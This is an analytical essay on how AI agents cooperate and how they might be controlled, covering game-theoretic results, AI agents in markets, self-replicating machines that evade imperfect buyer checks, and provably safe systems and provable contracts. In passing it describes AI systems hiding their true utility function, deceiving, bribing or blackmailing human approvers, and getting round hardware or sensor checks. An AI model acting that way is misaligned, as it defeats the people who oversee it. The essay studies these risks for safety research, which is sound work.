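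He calls the resulting standoff "mutually assured distraction". Both sides use up resources on hiding and searching, so both have a reason to prefer what he calls a rational peace. Its terms would include source code that the parties reveal to each other, surveillance with proven limits, and a constitution that guarantees rights.

### Repeated dealings between limited machines

Some cooperation may need no contract. Omohundro uses the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two towns' radar problem. In his version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

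Suppose the players meet 100 times and both use Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each scores 300. A player could score 301 by defecting only in the last round, but defecting any earlier lowers the total because the opponent retaliates. A player must therefore count to 100 to gain from defecting. A machine with fewer than 100 internal states cannot count that far, so its best reply to Tit-for-Tat is Tit-for-Tat.

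Neyman's theorem, which Russell and Subramanian also cited, extends cooperation to machines that can count the rounds. In Omohundro's summary, the players keep a large set of long "calling cards". Each player picks a card at random, announces it and sends it, and they cooperate only if both send the right card. Storing the cards uses up the memory a player would need to cheat at the end.

Neyman's 1995 survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* also shows that once the number of states is exponential in the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players, so both always defect. Real computers are far beyond this point. A memory of *n* bits has 2^n states, so 100 bits, or less than 13 bytes, are enough to record every move the opponent makes in 100 rounds and to follow any strategy.

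Omohundro recognises this and proposes charging the players for memory and computation. A player that keeps count may then lose more than the one point it gains by doing so, and he concludes that Tit-for-Tat becomes the dominant strategy. This conclusion is too strong, since a dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent that always defects, Tit-for-Tat scores 99 over 100 rounds and constant defection scores 100.

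Penalizing memory use can also prevent cooperation. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who choose a machine with the highest average payoff and, among those, the one with the fewest states. He found that cooperation cannot be the outcome. Tit-for-Tat shows why this might happen. When two Tit-for-Tat players meet, neither needs to retaliate, so either can save a state by always cooperating. Its opponent then does better by always defecting.

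### Where the balance of power fails

Neyman's survey somewhat supports the idea that a weak machine can resist a stronger one. In each round of matching pennies, two players show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A machine with fewer states than its opponent can keep the result close to even by playing a long sequence that looks random, as long as the larger machine's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the smaller machine's. If the larger machine's advantage is more than exponential, it can work out the sequence and win almost every round.

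The smaller machine does surprisingly well by this standard. With 40 bits of memory it has about 1.1 trillion states, so its opponent would need roughly that many bits, or about 140 gigabytes. The theorems concern ever larger machines, so these figures are only a rough guide.

But few real conflicts are guessing games. An opponent with enough weapons can destroy the whole area without predicting where a machine will move. In his 2009 slides, Omohundro asked whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins. In 2010 he claimed that weaker agents can hold their own "within certain bounds", but did not calculate them.

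If two machines are dividing 100 units and the stronger is certain to win a fight that would destroy nothing, it expects all 100 and has no reason to accept less. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly found that a maximiser trades with people only while trade gains it more than force. Omohundro's requirements for a social contract include limiting the maximum power of individuals. The cost of fighting cannot secure that limit, because an agent that has already outgrown the others loses little by refusing it.

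### Programs that read each other

Software agents can make promises in a way that people cannot. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes "program equilibria", which Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other's. If both submit "Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both cooperate and get a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

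Comparing the programs' texts is fragile, because one extra space would make two programs defect that would otherwise cooperate. Omohundro suggests that each side provide a program with a proof that it will cooperate if the other does. Each program checks the other's proof before acting, so two differently written programs can cooperate.

The players must also know that the program they have read is the one that will run. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro pointed out that an agent's best strategy might be to convince others that it values retaliation while hiding its real utility function. He suggested that the parties jointly inspect a separate agent, similar to an escrow agent, and let it act for them. That agent must run on hardware that neither side can alter.

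Agreements that help the parties can harm everyone else. Omohundro's examples of cooperation include airlines' frequent-flyer programmes, which lock in customers so that rival airlines can raise their prices. If AI agents can easily make binding agreements, they will also be able to form cartels easily.

### What the first welfare theorem requires

Competition between sellers is the usual protection against this. The first welfare theorem says that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, so no feasible change would be a Pareto improvement. It has several conditions:

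- Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is large enough to change them.
- Everything that matters to anyone has a price, so nobody can pollute another person's air free of charge.
- Everyone buys what they most prefer among the things they can afford, and would always like a little more of something.

The proof is short for an economy in which people trade goods they already own. Let *p* be the prices, ω_i what person *i* owns, and x_i what that person buys. Suppose another arrangement *y* makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who prefers y_i to x_i could not have afforded it, so p·y_i > p·ω_i. For everyone else, p·y_i ≥ p·ω_i, because otherwise they could have bought something slightly better than x_i with the money left over. Adding these up gives

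p·Σ y_i > p·Σ ω_i

so *y* costs more than everything in the economy is worth. It must therefore use goods that do not exist.

If machines own almost everything, an arrangement that leaves people with almost nothing can still be efficient, because helping people would make the machines worse off. The theorem protects only what people bring to the market, which may be very little if machines do all the paid work.

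### Why AI agents may not meet the conditions

Hadfield and Koh doubt that AI agents would meet the theorem's conditions even when they shop for people. The theorem assumes that purchases follow the buyers' preferences, but an instruction to an AI agent is incomplete in the same way as an employment contract. An agent may therefore buy its owner the wrong things. It may also distort prices, so that other buyers and sellers misjudge what people want.

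Prices can stay close to accurate despite such mistakes if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge what their owners would pay for an umbrella, with a typical error of $5. If the errors are independent, their average is typically about 16 cents. If the agents all run the same model and it overestimates by $5, the market behaves as if people valued umbrellas at $5 more than they do. Relying on a few models therefore harms markets in the same way that it harms averages of AI forecasts.

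An AI agent can sometimes help people by departing from their preferences. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $10 for a product and its only seller charges $10. An agent that never recommends paying more than $6 may force the seller to cut the price. Hadfield and Koh cite models in which biased recommendations reduce a monopolist's price in this way, and others in which lower prices more than make up for the agents' mistakes.

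AI agents can also raise prices. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to charge more than the competitive price, in laboratory studies and in real markets. Nobody has to instruct them to collude. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early and never discover that a lower price would win customers. A company that supplies agents to several competing firms might gain clients by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high.

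Delegated bargaining has a similar danger. Suppose two people can share $100 if their agents agree on a division. Either person gains by making their agent refuse anything less than $60, as long as the other agent is flexible. If both people do this, the agents cannot agree and the $100 is lost. People have always been able to hire stubborn negotiators, but they can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely.

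The condition that nobody can influence prices may also become harder to meet. Human firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly, need supervision and dislike some of their work. AI agents may share information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. Production may also create data that makes the agents more productive. Hadfield and Koh argue that if these advantages keep lowering a firm's costs as it grows, a few firms could come to dominate.

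These are mostly possibilities, and Hadfield and Koh present them as questions for economists. They think too little is known about how AI agents behave in groups to assume that models of human markets apply. Small differences from human behaviour can have large effects when all the agents respond to one another.

### Machines that copy themselves

Misaligned agents can also spread through a market without seeking power. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's code contains a number *h*, and the machine devotes its first *h* units of output to copies of itself and the rest to consumer goods.

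In the efficient equilibrium, *h* is 1 and each machine makes exactly one replacement. Suppose each machine produces three units in total, one for its replacement and two for people. A copying error then creates a machine with an *h* of 1.1, which leaves 1.9 units for people. If it gets as much electricity as the others, its descendants multiply by 1.1 in each generation. If it starts as one machine in a million, there would be as many of its descendants as ordinary machines after about 145 generations.

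Whether the market stops them depends on what buyers can see. If buyers can read the code perfectly, the price of machines with an *h* above 1 can fall to zero. A firm that owns one then cannot sell the extra copies, so it won't pay for the electricity to make them, and the variant stays rare. Ely and Szentes prove that such an efficient equilibrium exists and is stable. Transparency alone does not guarantee this outcome, because the variant would still spread if buyers paid the same price for every machine.

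If the code is unreadable, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The efficient equilibrium is then unstable. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce only machines, so people consume nothing.

The most surprising result concerns buyers who can see almost everything. Suppose they observe how many copies a machine's parent made, plus a random error between −a and a. They reject any machine whose signal is too high to have come from an ordinary parent. Even if a rejected machine leaves no descendants, the variant multiplies in each generation by at least

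h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is at most *x*. This equals 1 when *h* is 1, and it rises as *h* increases slightly, because the extra copies grow faster than the chance of detection.

For example, if the errors range from −0.1 to 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards both ends, buyers catch a variant with an *h* of 1.05 in 12.5% of cases. Its growth factor could be as low as 1.05 × 0.875, or 0.92, and it would die out. Buyers catch a variant with an *h* of 1.01 in only 0.5% of cases, so its growth factor is at least 1.01 × 0.995, or 1.005. A check ten times as accurate would stop this second variant but not one with an *h* of 1.0001. As long as the check is imperfect, some small variant gets through, and Ely and Szentes prove that only the equilibrium with no human consumption is stable.

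The proof depends on large errors being very rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time, which could be enough to reduce its numbers. The model also assumes that each machine's price depends on a single signal. Buyers who kept records of a machine's ancestors could average out the errors and notice a small excess. The prediction of zero consumption is therefore much less secure than the underlying claim that competition favours departures from people's interests that are too small for buyers to see.

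People in this model can switch off any machine without resistance, but they fail because they don't know which ones to switch off. A buyer with a reliable proof about a machine's code would be in the same position as the fully informed buyers, for whom the market can work.

### The Safe-AI Scaffolding strategy

Writing proofs about complicated software may require powerful AI, and that AI must itself be safe. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares the problem to building a stone arch, which is stable only when complete. Ancient builders put up a wooden form, laid the stones over it, and removed the wood once the arch could stand.

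His equivalent is a series of AI systems, each of which helps to build the next:

1. People build a limited system and prove that it is safe. Omohundro's 2009 roadmap gives the kind of limits he had in mind: computer hardware isolated from the software it runs, and factories and programs with proven limits on what they can do.
2. The limited system helps people to model human values and forms of government. It also helps to design a more powerful successor and to prove that the successor is safe.
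3. The successor does the same for a system with fewer limits, and the process repeats.
4. The later systems help to build an infrastructure that detects harmful AI, preferably before anyone deploys it, and stops it from causing damage.

The first stage is harder than it looks. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described a chess machine he had thought obviously harmless. Its utility function allowed it to run only on particular hardware and for one year, after which it would play the world champion and turn itself off. Carl Shulman pointed out that the machine can never be certain that a year has passed or that its opponent was the real champion. If its utility function heavily penalizes a mistake, it may use enormous resources to check both facts before it switches off.

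Omohundro considered giving a machine no utility if its beliefs about the world are false. The machine would then have a reason to avoid finding out that it was wrong. This helps to explain his interest in limits outside the machine, such as a power supply that stops after a year whatever the machine believes about the date.

Later stages inherit the mistakes of earlier ones. If each of ten stages has a 99% chance of avoiding serious error, and the errors are independent, the whole series has only about a 90% chance of avoiding one. A proof at each stage does not correct a mistake in the description of human values, because the next system will satisfy the wrong description.

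The fourth stage requires widespread surveillance, though Omohundro hopes AI could look for precisely defined kinds of dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. The strategy also takes time, and a developer who skips the scaffolding would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Omohundro says formalising human strengths and virtues will need much more research, yet in *Regulating AGI* he expects AGI by about 2030.

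### How a provable contract works

A provable contract turns a limit of this kind into a rule for one action. Suppose the two towns put $100,000 each into an account controlled by secure hardware. The hardware pays for the radar only if it receives valid digital signatures from both towns by a certain date, and otherwise returns the money. Each town can sign without trusting the other, because the hardware provides the enforcement that the vote needed to make cooperation safe.

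Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* describes how a contract can restrict what an AI agent controls. People write the contract's rules in a formal language that computers can check, such as Lean. The agent proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action obeys the rules. A small program checks the proof, and the hardware carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent's motives don't matter, because even a hostile agent cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

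*Provably safe systems* extends this to a whole network. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998, is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification when run. Compliant hardware would run only such software. Provable meta-contracts would govern changes to other contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the network with a terrorist group that wants AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. The design software would not produce a dangerous sequence. If the group used other software, the computer chips would not run it. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a safety proof. The attack would have to get through every check. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

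They also hope that contracts could make participants pay for the harm they cause others, which might "completely eliminate social dilemmas". This would meet the welfare theorem's requirement that everything that matters has a price. But a contract can charge a factory for its pollution only if someone has measured the harm and has the power to make the factory join, and proofs provide neither the measurement nor the power.

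*Regulating AGI* rejects the common proposal to have a person approve an AI system's actions. Omohundro argues that people are too slow and that an AI system could deceive, bribe or blackmail them. He wants people to write the rules and machines to enforce them. An AI system could then target the people who write or amend the rules, so the procedure for changing a contract needs at least as much protection as the contract itself.

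### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A weak checker can control a strong machine because proofs are much easier to check than to find. *Provably safe systems* mentions a 300-line proof checker for the formal language Metamath. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

Dividing a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If each step offers two choices, a program searching for a 40-step proof has about 1.1 trillion possibilities to check. If the program can divide the proof into two separate 20-step proofs, it has only about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at finding such divisions, as human programmers are when they split a large program into small functions.

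Automated proof has improved quickly. According to *Provably safe systems*, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. *Regulating AGI* reports that two later systems scored 88.9% and 92.2% on miniF2F, but this is a different set of mathematical problems, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Verified software is a more direct test, because the machine has to write a program as well as prove that it meets the specification. In 2025, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny (a programming language built for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These failures are less worrying than those of an ordinary program, because the checker rejects failed attempts and the machine can try again, but they still limit what people can build. If a project needs ten separate components and the machine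 gets one attempt at each, the chance of completing them all is about 14% at a success rate of 82%, and about two in a million at 27%. By late 2026, these rates are too old to be a good guide to what current systems can do.

A high success rate does not show that the programs do what people want. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This mistake is easy to see, but one in a formal version of a rule such as "cause no harm" would be harder to find. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro notes that formal descriptions are typically four to ten times as long as informal ones. A 100-page safety manual could become 1,000 pages of formal rules, and people would have to check that those rules matched the manual's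 meaning.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep people in charge of this step, with help from AI. An assistant could search for odd programs that satisfy a draft specification and show them to the people who wrote it. This search would have caught the empty list, but people would still need to recognise a bad result.

### The argument that proof is the only way

*Provably safe systems* is subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". Its argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation they allow. From this and the fact that a computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

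This argument is sound for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but it concerns whether a proof exists, and engineers only know whether they have found one. A memory of 1,024 bytes can be in 2^8192 states, so a safe program might have no proof short enough for anyone to find. An attacker looking for a flaw also faces a difficult search. The theorem gives a reason to distrust systems without proofs, but it does not show that every such system will fail.

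Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an infrastructure could be safe even if no one has written the proofs. They object that people would then have to rely on evidence, which an intelligent adversary can manipulate. This is a better argument for proofs than the one from Gödel's theorem, and it applies most strongly where an attacker can test a system many times and needs to succeed only once.

Their 2023 proposal would also exclude most current AI. They expected powerful systems to generally run as verified conventional code, because neural networks seem too messy to verify. AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as a program. *Regulating AGI* focuses more on checking the output of untrusted AI systems. People can ask such a system for a program and a proof, check the proof, and use the program without understanding the network that wrote it. This approach is much less demanding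 because it doesn't require a breakthrough in interpreting neural networks.

### Proofs about the physical world

A proof about a computer system depends on assumptions about how the hardware behaves, and an attacker can look for cases where they are false. Omohundro gives the example of "row hammer" attacks on memory chips, in which reading certain memory locations in a rapid pattern can change bits stored elsewhere. A proof that a program never changes a password would not hold under such an attack if it assumed that memory changes only when the program writes to it.

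Omohundro proposes including the effect in the model and proving that the program never uses a dangerous pattern. This works for an effect that engineers already know about. The original proof was also correct, and engineers could not have learned from it that an assumption was wrong.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubts anyone could prove that a practical AI system would never drift far from its original goal, because a system simple enough for such a proof would probably need an impossible amount of computing power.

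The second doubt is weaker against provable contracts than against a proof about the AI system itself. The designers of a lock that opens only for a valid signature don't need a theory of the goals of the machine behind it. They just have to describe the lock, which is far simpler. The first doubt still applies, because the lock is a physical object and a powerful machine might find a way to open it that the designers' model leaves out.

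*Provably safe systems* lists much of this as unfinished work. Its challenge problems include:

- Hardware models: engineers need to limit the error between a mathematical description and the real device, and work out what that error could do.
- Tampering: sensors would have to detect every physically possible attack. A device could then erase its secret keys, though an attacker might trigger this deliberately to put it out of action.
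- Probabilities: where certainty is impossible, a proof should show that the chance of a bad outcome is below a stated limit.

Even a perfect device checks only what its sensors report. Suppose a contract allows the missile battery to fire only if no aircraft is within five kilometres. If an attacker feeds the radar false data that hides an aircraft within that range, the battery can prove that the data shows no aircraft there and then shoot the hidden aircraft down.

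Rules can also fail because people apply them badly. Tegmark and Omohundro say that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was eight zeros. They offer this as a reason for formal verification, and say it is easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. But a lock that accepted only eight zeros would have met that specification, unless it also required a code that an attacker could not guess.

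The difficulty of proving that an AI agent follows a rule depends on what the rule is about. Computers represent signatures, spending and file access exactly, so proofs can give strong protection for rules about them if the hardware is sound. A rule that a new molecule must be safe for people is harder to prove, because no existing model covers everything a molecule might do in a body. A DNA synthesis machine could instead accept only sequences that an approved laboratory has signed. The machine's compliance would be provable, but safety would depend on the laboratory's judgement.

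### Who has to install the contracts

A provable contract binds only those who have to use it. Omohundro reports that people have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and many AI models run on ordinary computers that don't require proofs. He replies that harm generally comes from what a model does, so the checks can be placed where it acts, such as in drones, laboratories and online services. An attacker will look for a drone without a check, so *Provably safe systems* calls for global standards that all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to follow.

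Governments would have to impose these standards on companies that gain from avoiding them. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that no technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. Omohundro's theory of cooperation leaves open how to hold a stronger agent to an agreement that the balance of power no longer supports. Secure hardware could do this, but people would have to install it while they could still make the stronger agents and their owners accept it.
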